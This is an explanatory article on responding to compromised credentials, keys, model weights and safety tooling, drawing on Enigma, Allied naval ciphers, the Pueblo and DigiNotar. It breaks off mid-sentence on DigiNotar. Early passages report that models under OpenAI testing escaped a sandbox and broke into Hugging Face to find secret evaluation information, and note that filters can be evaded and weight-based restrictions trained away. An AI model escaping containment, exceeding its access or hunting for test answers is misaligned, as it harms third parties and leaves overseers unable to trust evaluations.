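# How developers respond when their keys, models or security measures are compromised

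## What does it mean for a secret to be compromised, and what can be done about it?

Computer security depends on secrets, such as passwords, that protect something only as long as the wrong people do not have them. Companies also keep secret numbers that encrypt their data or mark software as theirs, and AI developers guard the files that make up their most capable models. A secret is compromised when someone who should not have it knows, holds or can use it. A protective measure, such as a filter, is compromised once an attacker has learned how to get past it.

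The owner of a compromised secret can investigate, replace the secret, or keep trusting it. Navies faced this choice in the Second World War when the enemy captured their cipher machines, and several AI companies faced it in 2026 over keys, credentials, models and test environments.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) considers a key compromised when its protections have failed and it can no longer be trusted to do its job, even if nobody can prove that a thief has used it. This definition, from *Recommendation for Key Management*, NIST's guidance for federal agencies, also covers keys that someone has altered or swapped and keys whose ownership is no longer certain.

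### What each secret does

A *credential* lets a person or program into a system. Passwords are credentials, and so are tokens, which a system typically issues to someone who has already logged in. API keys are also credentials. They are long strings of characters that a program sends with each request it makes to an online service through an application programming interface (API). The service often checks little besides the key, so a stranger who has it can do whatever the owner's account allows.

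An *encryption key* is a number used to turn readable data into unreadable data, or back again. Symmetric encryption uses the same key for both. In asymmetric encryption, anyone may have the public key, which encrypts the data, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. NIST points out that a thief with the decryption key can read all the data it decrypts, past and future. With a symmetric key, the thief can also encrypt false messages and pass them off as real. The thief also needs the encrypted data to read it, but may have been recording it for years.

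A *signing key* is also a private key, used to show where something came from. A developer runs a calculation on a file and the key, then attaches the result, called a signature, to the file. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Smith (2019), in *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI) Design*, states the assumption behind this check, which is that only the rightful owner has the private key. If a thief also has it, the thief's signatures are just as valid. Somebody must also vouch for who owns the key, so a trusted body called a certificate authority issues a *certificate*, a public statement that ties the key to a named owner.

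An attacker who steals a signing key can publish malicious software that computers accept as the developer's own. The makers of the Stuxnet malware did this with keys belonging to the hardware firms Realtek and JMicron (Galal, Mannan and Youssef, 2022, *Blindfold*). Some companies also sign login tokens, and a thief who has that key can forge a login. For websites, Galal and colleagues rank the damage by who lost the key. A certificate authority is the worst case, because the thief can issue certificates that browsers trust for sites the thief does not own. A content delivery network is next, because it serves other firms' web pages and often holds their private keys. A single web server ranks lowest, because its loss exposes only the few sites on it.

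A signature made before its key was compromised can still have some value. NIST gives the example of a message that arrives on day 1, signed with a key that someone compromises on day 15. A recipient who has kept the message in safe storage since day 1 can still have confidence in it, though that confidence then depends on the storage as much as on the signature.

*Model weights* are the numbers that an AI model learned in training. According to a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation, a thief who has them needs only two other things to run the model. One is computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, which the thief might infer from the weights. By contrast, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The developer's restrictions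 don't protect a stolen copy for long either, because many of them are in the weights and an attacker can remove them with a fairly small amount of further training, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026).

Stealing a model's weights differs from getting into a restricted model with somebody else's password, because someone who logs in is using the model on the developer's machines, and the developer can cut off their access.

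*Safety tooling* means the monitors, filters, isolated test environments and secret test answers that a developer uses to check or restrain a model. Someone who knows what a filter blocks can word a request to avoid it. A model that has the answers to a test can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got out of a "sandbox", a test environment cut off from the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the models were looking for secret information they could use in the evaluation, according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. Part of the harm in such a case is that the developer can no longer be sure what its test results mean.

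### The machine and the key

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now known as *Kerckhoffs's principle*, is that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system".

An army gives the same device to thousands of people, and sooner or later the enemy will capture one, buy one or bribe somebody who operates one. According to a former official of the National Security Agency's computer security centre, whose remark was passed on by the American security researcher Steven Bellovin, the standard assumption there was that serial number 1 of any new device went to the Kremlin. Replacing every device in the field is slow and expensive, while replacing a key may only require sending out a new number. A sensible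 designer therefore puts all the secrecy into the key, which is the smallest part of the system and the easiest to change.

Losing a machine is therefore different from losing a key. If the cipher meets Kerckhoffs's standard, an enemy who captures a machine learns how messages are scrambled but must still guess which of a vast number of settings the sender chose. An enemy who captures a key can read the messages sent under it, including new ones until the sender changes the key. An owner who loses one machine may therefore be right to keep using the others, as the German navy reasoned about its Enigma cipher machine. But Kerckhoffs's principle is a requirement for designers, and a given machine may not meet it. If the cipher is weaker than its owners believe, a captured machine helps the enemy find the weaknesses. The enemy may also have captured the current keys with the machine.

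Model weights don't fit this way of thinking well, because the secret is the product itself, can run to terabytes, and has no small part that the developer could change after a loss. RAND finds, however, that their size makes copying easier to notice or prevent.

### What the owner can do

*Removal* deletes the exposed copy of a secret, such as a password on a web page, but leaves the secret valid, so anyone who already copied it can keep using it. *Revocation* invalidates the secret, so systems stop accepting it. *Rotation* issues a new secret and moves every system from the old one to it. If a company revokes the old secret before it has finished rotating, the thief loses access at once, but so does every company program that still uses that secret. If it rotates first, its programs keep working, but the thief keeps access for longer.

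Replacing a single compromised credential can take minutes, and the slowest part is finding every program that depends on it. NIST therefore recommends a written recovery plan that includes an inventory of all keys, the names of the people to notify, and monitoring of the replacement work to make sure it covers every system.

A signing key is harder to replace because outsiders rely on it. Revocation protects users only if their software checks for it, and the old key may have signed programs that people still run. Galal and colleagues describe how Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, revoked more than three million certificates because of a software bug and gave the affected websites 24 hours to deal with it. They think the number could be much higher if someone stole the authority's own key. When a root authority, which vouches for the other authorities in the chain, has its key compromised,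 everyone who relies on it has to install a new root certificate. NIST says that this typically takes expensive physical procedures, and that elaborate precautions beforehand may be justified.

The developer of a hosted model can revoke access, update safeguards or shut the model down, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses these powers over any copy of the weights that someone else has downloaded.

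The remaining responses usually accompany a replacement. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes how Fireworks, which supplies computing infrastructure for AI, used several together. The company discovered a breach on 6 October 2026, hired outside investigators, notified the affected customers and was revoking the compromised credentials when it published its update in November. Customers need to know about a breach because they may have to replace some of the stolen secrets themselves. *Rebuilding* means wiping the affected machines and setting them up again from clean copies. Without it, an intruder who still has access to the machines can read the new password as soon as it arrives.

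Suspending use of a compromised secret gives people time to work out what happened. Suspending a signing key, however, doesn't prevent a thief from signing with it. Continuing to use a compromised key can also be legitimate, within limits. NIST allows an owner to keep using one to decrypt old data or check old signatures, under controlled conditions, as long as whoever uses the results knows the danger. The owner must stop using the key to protect anything new.

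What each response achieves depends on the secret:

| Response | Credential | Encryption key | Signing key | Model weights | Safety tooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Useful where logs record each use | Weak: a thief can decrypt on their own machine | Partial: forgeries may surface | May show the copying, but not later use | Useful: shows which results to doubt |
| Remove the exposed copy | Secret still works | Secret still works | Secret still works | No help once a copy is out | No help once someone has read it |
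| Revoke | Works, often in minutes | Protects new data only | Works where software checks | Impossible for the copy | Retires a spoiled test |
| Rotate | Works | Protects new data only | Works, at a cost to users | A new model leaves the old copy usable | Works, but new tests and filters take time |
| Rebuild | Needed if the intruder may still be inside | Needed if the intruder may still be inside | Needed if the intruder may still be inside | Protects the next model only | Repairs a broken sandbox |
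| Notify | Customers can replace their own secrets | Correspondents can treat old messages as public | Users can reject doubtful signatures | Others can prepare | Readers can discount the test results |
| Suspend use | Works if it locks the account | Protects new data only | Does not stop forgeries | No effect on the copy | Stops tests that mean little |
| Carry on | Leaves the thief inside | Tolerable for reading old data | Tolerable for checking old signatures | Unavoidable as far as the copy goes | Leaves results in doubt |

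### The exposure window

The harm from a leak depends partly on the *exposure window*, the time between a secret's exposure and the moment it stops working. For example, a programmer might publish some code at nine on Monday morning, forgetting that it contains an API key. At 9.20 a stranger's program, which scans new code for keys, copies it. At three in the afternoon the programmer notices and deletes the file, but doesn't revoke the key. A colleague hears about the leak and revokes the key at nine on Thursday morning. The key was public for six hours, but the window lasted 72, and the stranger could use the key for nearly all of that time. If the company had used keys that expire an hour after it issues them, the window would have closed by ten on Monday without anyone having to revoke the key.

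NIST recommends limiting how long encryption keys are used for a similar reason: a key that protects less material exposes less when it leaks. But replacing a leaked key protects only new data, and the thief can still read anything already recorded. Copied model weights remain exposed indefinitely.

### How an organisation finds out

The imaginary programmer at least knew that the key had been exposed. Organisations often know less, and their response depends a good deal on what kind of evidence they have.

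The clearest sign of a compromise is when the owner finds the secret in the wrong place or sees an intruder's traces in its records. Even this can leave many questions unanswered. When Hugging Face discovered the July break-in, it knew that someone had accessed internal datasets and company credentials. It did not know who, and it was not sure whether customer or partner data was affected, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. OpenAI later announced that its own models were responsible.

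An unexplained anomaly is weaker evidence of a compromise. For example, an opponent may keep turning up where only someone reading the messages would know to look, or an employee's account may log in from two continents within an hour. Either could have an innocent explanation, such as luck or software that disguises the employee's location, and an owner who doesn't want to replace anything can usually find one. NIST makes anyone who suspects a compromise responsible for reporting it, including an outsider who notices that protected data has leaked.

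Sometimes an organisation learns of a compromise through a warning from outside. The Fireworks breaches affected some customers of the software company Notion, which said it had received notice of the incident. When the theft happened on somebody else's machines, a warning may be all that an organisation gets, and it then has to decide how far to believe a report it can't check.

The remaining case is a secret that was exposed without proof that anyone took it. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL encryption software that became public in 2014, let attackers read parts of a server's memory, possibly including its private keys. The owner of an affected server knew that someone could have taken the keys but had no proof that anyone had. D-Link, which makes network equipment, put itself in a similar position by including a code-signing key and its passphrase in a firmware update. A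 user who downloaded the update found them, and everyone else who downloaded it had them too.

Companies in this position often say that they have found no evidence of misuse. The value of that statement depends on how likely they were to detect misuse if it had happened. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a one-in-five chance that someone has used its exposed key. If its logs would show nine out of ten such uses, a clean search lowers the chance to about 2 per cent (0.02 divided by 0.82). If they would show only one in ten, a clean search lowers it only to about 18 per cent (0.18 divided by 0.98). The company could truthfully publish the same statement in both cases. With a stolen encryption key, the low detection rate is more likely, because a thief can decrypt recorded messages on their own computer without touching the owner's systems.

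## Why did navies keep trusting captured cipher machines?

In the autumn of 1941, the British were reading the orders sent to German submarines (U-boats) within about two days, and Allied convoys kept slipping past the U-boats waiting for them in the Atlantic. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected that the British were reading his orders. The naval staff in Berlin investigated and told him that this was very unlikely.

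The staff knew that the British had captured German cipher equipment, but they expected regular key changes to keep messages secure. They would have been right if the machine had met Kerckhoffs's standard, which requires a cipher to stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The machine didn't meet that standard, at least as the Germans used it, and the way the investigators weighed the warning signs made them unlikely to discover this.

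### How Enigma worked

The German navy's cipher machine, Enigma, looked like a typewriter with a panel of small lamps. When the operator pressed a letter, a current ran through a plugboard and three wheels to a reflector, which sent it back by another path to light the lamp for a different letter. Inside each wheel, 26 wires joined the contacts on one side to those on the other in a scrambled order. The first wheel moved one place with every letter typed, and the next wheel moved occasionally, so an A might become a Q the first time and a T the next. Someone whose machine had the same settings could type the scrambled letters and read the original from the lamps.

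A US Navy manual, *German Naval Ciphers* (1944), counts the machine's possible settings. The operator chose three wheels from eight and arranged them in one of 336 ways. Each wheel could start in any of 26 positions, which gave 17,576 starting combinations. Ten plugboard cables each swapped a pair of letters, leaving six letters unchanged, and could be connected in about 150 trillion ways. By mid-1943 the U-boats also had a fourth wheel and a choice of reflectors, which multiplied the total by 104. An operator could then encipher a given message in about 93 sextillion ways (9.3 × 10²²).

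Sender and receiver had to agree on the settings, so the navy printed key sheets a month at a time. The sheets gave the choice of wheels, which typically changed every two days, and the plugboard connections, which changed daily. For each message, the operator usually chose the wheels' starting position and sent it in disguised form with the message. An enemy who captured a machine and its key sheets could read everything until the end of the month. The navy printed the sheets in soluble ink so a crew could destroy them in water.

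### The inquiry of September and October 1941

Dönitz first worried about his ciphers in April 1941, apparently without cause. On 9 May the British boarded U-110 and took its Enigma machine. They also captured cipher papers from German weather ships. By September they could read U-boat messages about 41 hours after transmission, and by October the delay was down to 26 hours. The historian Timothy Mulligan reconstructed the German navy's response in *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (1985), which the Naval Submarine League published as a digest.

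Dönitz raised the matter with the Naval War Staff in early September. On the 19th, before the full investigation it ordered had begun, the staff replied that "a penetration of our cipher does not come into question", though it also ordered extra precautions. On 27 September a British submarine surprised U-67 and U-111 at a refuelling rendezvous off the Cape Verde Islands, far from where a submarine would normally be. Dönitz told the staff that either the ciphers were compromised or there was a traitor.

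The staff's report, which it finished on 24 October, examined four cases.

One British message that the Germans intercepted, dated 6 September, showed U-boats in the southern Atlantic that were still on their way there and had apparently kept radio silence. The investigators compared it with other British summaries and decided that sightings and direction-finding (working out where a radio signal comes from) could explain it. The three U-boats had in fact radioed their positions while west of Spain, and one had sunk a Dutch tanker on the way.

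The staff explained the submarine at the rendezvous differently. They thought the British would hardly have sent a single boat to set a trap, so it was more likely to be inspecting places where U-boats might refuel. The investigators did notice that U-111 had named the meeting place, Tarafo Bay, in a radio message. They also said that far too many naval offices had access to U-boat traffic, and proposed ending access for most of them.

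The British had taken the supply ship *Gedania* and claimed to have taken a submarine, U-570, intact. If they had a machine and all its papers, they could in theory read German messages as quickly as the Germans could. But the investigators believed that the radio crews had time to destroy the most important code books, and British press reports about U-570 suggested the same. Without every part of the system, the investigators wrote, the enemy faced a great deal of trial and error "with little probability of success". In any case, the code table aboard U-570 would expire at the end of October.

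The last case was a British order of 17 September that regulated shipping on either side of St Paul Rocks, between the North and South Atlantic. The order suggested that the British knew where the U-boats patrolled. The staff attributed this to sighting reports, air reconnaissance, excellent British direction-finding and careful staff work, but added that too many Germans had access to the codes "to preclude the possibility of betrayal".

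These explanations were plausible. Allied spies were active, and the Germans could hear the spies' radio traffic increase whenever a German warship passed through the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. British direction-finding was also good. The four cases didn't include the capture of U-110, which had helped the British most, because the Germans didn't know about it. In December Dönitz reported that a "special source" had confirmed that U-570's crew had destroyed its cipher papers. Mulligan thinks this confirmation may have come from prisoners who wrote home in a prearranged code, but British intelligence may also have let the message through, or even supplied it.

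A change of cipher that the navy had already planned restored German security for a time. Some vessels began using a new U-boat cipher, Triton, in October 1941. The staff took the capture of U-570 as a reason to hurry the change, and limited Triton to eight naval commands and six U-boat flotillas. In February 1942 Triton moved to a four-wheel Enigma, and the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park could not read it again until December, according to the historian Rebecca Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*. The navy still believed the old cipher was sound when it replaced it, but the replacement did more to protect the U-boats than the investigation did.

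### What the four clues were worth together

The investigators looked for the most probable source in each case separately, and each time they judged a broken cipher less likely than some other explanation. But several weak clues can together amount to fairly strong evidence, which investigators miss if they dismiss the clues one at a time.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the staff first put the chance that the British had broken the cipher at 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99, and that each of the four clues was three times as likely to turn up if the cipher was broken as if it was safe. Each clue multiplies the odds by three, so they are 3 to 99 after one clue and 81 to 99, or 45 per cent, after all four. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a staff that began at 10 per cent.

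| Clues taken into account | Chance that the cipher is broken, starting from 1% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% |
| One | 3% | 25% |
| Two | 8% | 50% |
| Three | 21% | 75% |
| Four | 45% | 90% |

Suppose an investigator starts with a 1 per cent chance that a cipher is broken, and one clue raises it to 3 per cent. He is right to think that something else probably caused the clue. But he is wrong to go back to 1 per cent before considering each new clue, because he will then never get above 3 per cent, however many similar clues he finds. Finding an innocent explanation for a clue doesn't cancel it either, since the calculation already allows for innocent explanations.

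The multiplication assumes that the clues are independent, meaning that for someone who already knows whether the cipher is broken, learning of one clue doesn't change how likely the others are. The real clues weren't quite independent. Good direction-finding could have produced both the message of 6 September and the order of 17 September without any codebreaking, so the two should perhaps count as one, which lowers the answer from 45 to 21 per cent. The investigators had also picked these cases because they looked suspicious, and anyone who goes through months of naval traffic will find a few odd incidents, even if the cipher is safe.

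The British also worked to weaken the clues. Ratcliff explains that Allied commanders could act on a decrypted message only if a second source, such as a prisoner's interrogation or a direction-finding fix, could account for what they knew. A broken cipher therefore left much the same traces as a safe one would have. If these precautions had made each clue only one and a half times as likely with a broken cipher as with a safe one, instead of three times, all four together would have raised the chance that the cipher was broken only from 1 to about 5 per cent.

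Explaining incidents after the fact was therefore a poor way to find out whether Enigma was broken. The staff could have radioed a false rendezvous and waited to see whether the enemy came, or had its own codebreakers attack Enigma messages. It also did not need to be sure that the cipher was broken before replacing it. If trusting a broken cipher would have done the navy ten times as much harm as needlessly replacing a safe one, replacement made sense once the chance that Enigma was broken exceeded about 9 per cent.

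### The reviews of 1943 and 1944

Dönitz kept asking whether his ciphers were secure. A Washington Times review of Ratcliff's book (2006) mentions major investigations in 1941 and 1942, both of which concluded that the enemy could read Enigma only with captured key settings or help from spies. Dönitz suspected a compromise again in February 1943, two months after Bletchley Park had broken back into Triton, and the staff again judged the ciphers safe. In March the U-boats did great damage to the convoys, which convinced him that his messages were secure. In May the Allies defeated the U-boats so badly that he withdrew most of them from the North Atlantic. This time he had no new cipher ready. He concentrated on Allied radar, and the Germans dismissed persistent rumours about their codes as propaganda meant to lower the crews' morale.

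The strongest warning came that August. Between the 3rd and the 11th, Allied forces turned up at every U-boat rendezvous, according to Joseph Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, an article that the US National Security Agency declassified in 2007. On the 10th the Abwehr, German military intelligence, received a message through Switzerland. Its source, a Swiss-American in the US Navy Department, reported that the Allies had been deciphering the orders to U-boats for several months and were reading all of them. The German navy's cipher security office replied that continuous reading was out of the question, but that the enemy might have recovered cipher material from a sunken U-boat, according to *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States Department* (2014), a blog post that reproduces archival documents. The office ordered an emergency change of settings under the keyword Andromeda.

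The German navy responded to the warning with a remedy for a different problem, though a review of Ratcliff's book, Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), sums up the German response as "little action". Each ship carried a sealed envelope with a keyword on the outside and a second word inside. In one example from the British codebreakers' own history, the word inside is DANZIG. D is the fourth letter of the alphabet, so the operator added four to the number of each wheel on the key sheet, starting again from one after eight. The letters A, N and Z shifted the lettered rings on the wheels, and I, the ninth letter, moved every plugboard letter nine places along.

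This was an easy way to change every key at once without sending out new paper. But someone who had captured the old key sheet had only 208 combinations to try, from eight possible wheel orders and 26 plugboard arrangements. The British thought the measure had "nuisance value". It gave no lasting protection against codebreakers who had never needed the key sheet.

In March 1944 the Allies used decrypted messages to attack another refuelling rendezvous, in the Indian Ocean, and sank the tanker *Brake*. Some Allied officers feared that the attack had given away their codebreaking. Mulligan reports that the German navy again blamed direction-finding and made no basic change to its ciphers. Meyer describes the same episode as a "cipher crisis" that led to separate settings for each U-boat. Both accounts can be right, since the navy kept the same machine but spread its messages over many more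 keys. The 2014 blog post dates the individual keys to late 1944 and suggests that the Allies could reliably find the settings until then.

Also in 1944, the navy finally assigned someone, a young lieutenant named Hans-Joachim Frowein, to try seriously to break Enigma. Within a few months he showed that he could recover the key of a four-wheel machine if he could guess a short stretch of the original message. Meyer gives its length as 50 letters, and the blog post gives it as 25. The navy decorated Frowein and ordered changes to the wheels, but too late to make a difference.

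### Why the number of settings misled the Germans

In September 1942 British interrogators recorded a captured U-boat radio operator telling another prisoner, a commando, that nobody would ever break the German navy's code. The commando replied that everyone says that about their own code, but the operator dismissed this. He had some reason for his confidence, since the cipher machine's plugboard alone had 150 trillion possible arrangements, far more than anyone could check by hand.

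Ratcliff argues that numbers like this misled people who knew much more than he did. Enigma's original manufacturer had advertised more than 15 trillion possible substitutions for each letter, and in an age of punched cards a figure that large suggested extraordinary security. In the subtitle of her 2003 article, *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, she blames the Germans for neglecting the practical mathematics of cipher machines.

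The number of settings determines how long an attack would take if the attacker had to try them one by one. An eight-digit combination lock has 100 million combinations, but a burglar who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 80 tries, ten for each dial. Enigma had a similar weakness. Because each plugboard cable swapped two letters in both directions, the Allies could build a circuit that tested all 150 trillion plugboard arrangements "in the flash of a current", in the words of the US Navy's manual. For a three-wheel machine, this left 336 wheel orders and 17,576 starting points, or about six million possibilities, which a fast machine could run through. The four-wheel version raised this to about 600 million, and the Allies had to build faster machines to test them.

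The attack also needed a crib, a guess at some of the words in a message. The Germans made guessing easy by reusing stock phrases and by often sending one message in several ciphers almost unchanged, so anyone who had read it in one cipher had a crib for the others. Their clerks also followed habits when they made up the key sheets. They tended to avoid putting the same wheel in the same place twice in a row or repeating a wheel order within a given period, though random choice would sometimes produce both kinds of repeat. According to *German Naval Ciphers*, these habits halved the Allies' work.

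The German navy's regulations for Enigma, set out in a 1941 pamphlet, stayed in force unchanged for the rest of the war. They dealt with safes, limits on who might know the procedures, and destroying the machine before capture. These were sensible rules against theft and betrayal, but they were written as if these were the only dangers. Captured German cryptanalysts told the Americans that they had stopped studying Enigma early on because continuing seemed pointless.

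Ratcliff doesn't think statistics explain everything. She attributes the defeat of Enigma less to a flaw in the technology than to the failure of a whole intelligence system. *Search for Security* finds that the naval investigators used flawed methods and refused to take rather obvious signs seriously. They were readier to believe that the Allies had better radar than that they had better codebreaking. Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist, sees this as confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes.

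They remained confident after the war. In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, who had led the German navy's radio intelligence service, still wrote that the Allies could not have read the navy's messages regularly. He argued that former enemy specialists had not told him of any such success, and that it would have shown up in the British messages his own service had read. This is another "no evidence" statement, and a weak one, because the British had taken great care to hide any sign of their success. Four years later the British government admitted Bletchley Park's codebreaking.

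### What the Germans did suspect

Meyer collected a good deal of evidence that the Germans did not simply trust Enigma.

After the invasion of Poland in 1939, German investigators found decrypted German messages among captured Polish papers. Polish mathematicians had been reading Enigma for years before the war. The German army studied the machine again and concluded that enciphering each message's starting position twice was a weakness. It didn't believe that the Poles had exploited this, since an attack would have needed either a special machine or a very long time on punched-card equipment. It still changed the procedure in 1940 and increased the number of plugboard cables from six to ten.

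This complicates Ratcliff's argument a little. The army's experts could conceive of a practical attack despite the number of settings, but they found it hard to imagine that anyone would go to so much trouble. When a prisoner in North Africa later mentioned that the British and Americans had a large "park" of punched-card machines, nobody followed it up.

The Germans took other precautions later. After the Allied landings in North Africa in late 1942, the air force's chief signals officer called Enigma only 50 per cent secure, though it is unclear what he meant by the figure, and banned radio for operational orders. The army relied on couriers and radio silence to prepare its Ardennes offensive in 1944. The army and air force also used a reflector that operators could rewire, which would have caused the Allies great difficulty if the Germans had used it widely and correctly. The navy planned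 to adopt it in 1942 but never did. By February 1943 a manufacturer was ready to produce a new kind of wheel that moved less regularly, but officials put off the decision because they still considered Enigma secure. They eventually ordered 12,000, which were nearly finished when the war ended.

Meyer infers from all this that the Germans may have known more than they admitted to their interrogators after the war. From 1943, he writes, they acted as if they knew that a large, mechanised Allied effort was attacking Enigma. But most of the precautions also make sense if the Germans feared that somebody was stealing or selling the keys, which Meyer himself says they suspected. If they had understood the Allies' actual method, they could have defeated it with a few simple changes. The evidence shows only that the Germans were worried. They never lost confidence in a second machine, a cipher teleprinter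 that the Allies called Tunny, although the Allies were reading that too.

The German departments also disagreed, and they didn't always share information that others needed. Germany had at least six major codebreaking organisations, with little cooperation between most of them, according to Weierud and Zabell (2019), in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*. An army officer named Kempe kept the captured Polish documents from Wilhelm Fenner, a senior cryptanalyst in the armed forces' high command, because the two were on bad terms. Fenner never saw them, and even after the war he wouldn't say for certain that the Poles had succeeded. The navy apparently never heard about the Polish decrypts. The high command didn't know about the Abwehr's warning from Washington because a directive from Hitler restricted who could know what. In 1944 the army examined the navy's Enigma procedures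 and called them "totally inadequate from the point of view of security".

The right-hand column of the table illustrates the harm this may have done. A naval investigator who knew in 1941 that the Poles had already broken an earlier Enigma would have had little reason to start at 1 per cent. If he had started at 10 per cent, the same four clues would have raised his estimate to 90 per cent.

The German navy's radio intelligence section employed 5,000 to 6,000 people during the war, chiefly to listen to Allied signals and attack Allied codes, and left the protection of German codes to a much smaller group. Few mathematicians worked there. Weierud and Zabell blame the German failure on how the Germans used their mathematicians rather than on a lack of talent, since some of the country's best served elsewhere in the cipher organisations.

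It is uncertain whether the Allies were any better at testing their own ciphers. *Times Higher Education*'s review of Ratcliff credits them with special teams that attacked their own side's systems and looked for errors. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Dermot Turing's *The Enigma Traitors* (2024) says that neither side was willing to give its secret messages to its own codebreakers and challenge them to break them. Both may be right about different ciphers at different times, and reviews are a weak basis for choosing between them. Turing's book also contains a story that suggests the British put reading German messages ahead of protecting their own. When they decided to give their army in North Africa an improved version of their Typex cipher machine, they found that Bletchley Park had dozens of the scarce machines and was using them to work on German messages.

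### The British convoy cipher

The British had their own compromised cipher and were slow to replace it. Naval Cypher No. 3 was a code book that gave each word or phrase a group of figures, which clerks then disguised with more figures from separate tables. The cipher came into force in June 1941 for messages between the British and American navies, according to the Admiralty's *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers* (1945), and it carried most of the traffic about Atlantic convoys. The Germans obtained copies of the basic book, which helped them read messages. They could usually read part of a message once they had three disguised with the same stretch of table, and sometimes they needed only two.

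In 1941 the Admiralty told the fleet that an official statement, which called its best codes and ciphers unbreakable if users followed the rules, was no longer entirely true. But new code books took a long time to produce and distribute. When the Admiralty set Naval Cypher No. 3 aside for use with the Americans, British ships had to keep using the previous book until January 1942, much longer than planned. An organisation with no replacement ready has a strong reason to hope that its current cipher is still secure.

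The US Navy's history, *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, describes how proof emerged that the Germans were reading an Allied cipher. An American unit called the Atlantic Section was reading U-boat traffic and saw that Dönitz's headquarters often told its captains to expect a convoy. These messages proved little, because any U-boat captain would expect convoys, and spies or air reconnaissance could have supplied the details. But on the night of 18 February 1943, headquarters rearranged its U-boats within half an hour and then carried out a very successful attack on convoy ON 166, which left the section with definite fears about the cipher.

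The section still could not prove anything. Proof required a German message that repeated the contents of a particular Allied dispatch, and such repetitions appeared only in orders that the Germans had enciphered twice, which were the hardest to read. The section also didn't receive the Allied dispatches it needed for comparison. The two navies' communications were so tangled that nobody seemed to know how many times a message might go out, or in which ciphers. The British had noted their own cases of compromise but had taken no action.

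In mid-May the section read three doubly enciphered orders to U-boats operating against convoys HX 237 and SC 129. It got access to the convoy files and found the Allied dispatches that the Germans must have read. The American naval command accepted the evidence and consulted the Admiralty. Further cases followed, and Naval Cypher No. 5 replaced No. 3 on 10 June, sixteen weeks after the night of ON 166 and less than four weeks after the proof.

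Mulligan contrasts this favourably with the German record. The Allies did get the right answer, but on weak evidence they acted no faster than Dönitz's staff. Unlike the Germans, they had the advantage of being able to read the enemy's messages and find their own words in them. Meyer gives similar examples. The British army changed all its systems in 1942 after it captured a German radio intelligence company in North Africa, and the German army made its changes of 1940 after seeing its own messages in Polish hands. Meyer concludes that it generally takes a shock to make anyone adopt a completely new cipher.

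Signs of German foreknowledge returned in September, and in October and November the Atlantic Section showed that the Germans had been reading the replacement, No. 5, as well. The new cipher had delayed the Germans by some months, but it was another code book, and their codebreakers had plenty of practice with those.

### The *Pueblo* and John Walker

In 1968 the US Navy had nearly the opposite problem from Dönitz. It knew it had lost cipher machines but didn't know that somebody was selling the keys.

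On 23 January 1968, North Korean forces seized the American intelligence ship USS *Pueblo*. Her crew tried to destroy the secret equipment and papers on board but ran out of time, and the North Koreans captured cipher machines of types that the US Navy used widely. The navy changed the keys and went on using the machines. This was reasonable by Kerckhoffs's principle, as long as the new keys stayed secret.

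A few months before North Korea captured the *Pueblo*, however, an American sailor named John Walker had gone to the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell secrets. Walker was a communications specialist with access to the key lists. He sold them to the Soviet Union for years, and later recruited a friend and members of his family to keep supplying them. The FBI arrested him in 1985. Most accounts hold that North Korea let Soviet specialists examine the *Pueblo*'s equipment, but it is harder to establish how much use they made of it.

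Changing the keys was the standard remedy for a captured machine, but it fails when the thief receives the new keys too. The Americans had a traitor who was selling their keys, and they took more than seventeen years to catch him. German investigators had earlier spent years looking for a traitor of this kind, but mathematicians were working out the German keys.

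## What happened when companies that others relied on lost their keys?

The navies used their keys to protect their own messages, so they suffered most of the harm when they misjudged a compromise. When an intruder gains access to a key that a company holds to protect its customers, the customers suffer most of the harm, and they often learn of the intrusion only if the company tells them.

DigiNotar and RSA lost their keys in 2011, as did Microsoft in 2023. All three acted soon after the first sign of an intrusion, but later events outside each company showed that the problem was bigger than the company had known or said.

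### DigiNotar, 2011

A group of notaries founded DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in 1998. Browsers worldwide trusted its certificates, and the Dutch government relied on them for services such as vehicle registration.

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site sends its certificate. The browser checks the signature on it against a built-in list of authorities and makes the site prove that it holds the matching private key. If both checks succeed, the browser shows the connection as secure. In 2011 browsers generally accepted a signature from any authority on the list. DigiNotar could sign a certificate for google.com even though Google had never asked it to, and so could anyone who gained control of DigiNotar's signing keys.

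DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing the key. The module stood in a locked room behind a hand scanner, and employees activated each key with a smartcard. *Black Tulip*, the final report by the Dutch security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), describes how an intruder got false certificates signed despite these protections. The intruder broke into the company's public web servers on 17 June 2011 and reached the servers that ran its certificate authorities on 1 July. Those servers could send the module a certificate to sign whenever a key was active, so the intruder didn't need to copy a key. Some keys were evidently active, because the servers had been automatically signing their regular lists of revoked certificates. After about a week of failed attempts, the intruder issued the first false certificate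 on 10 July.

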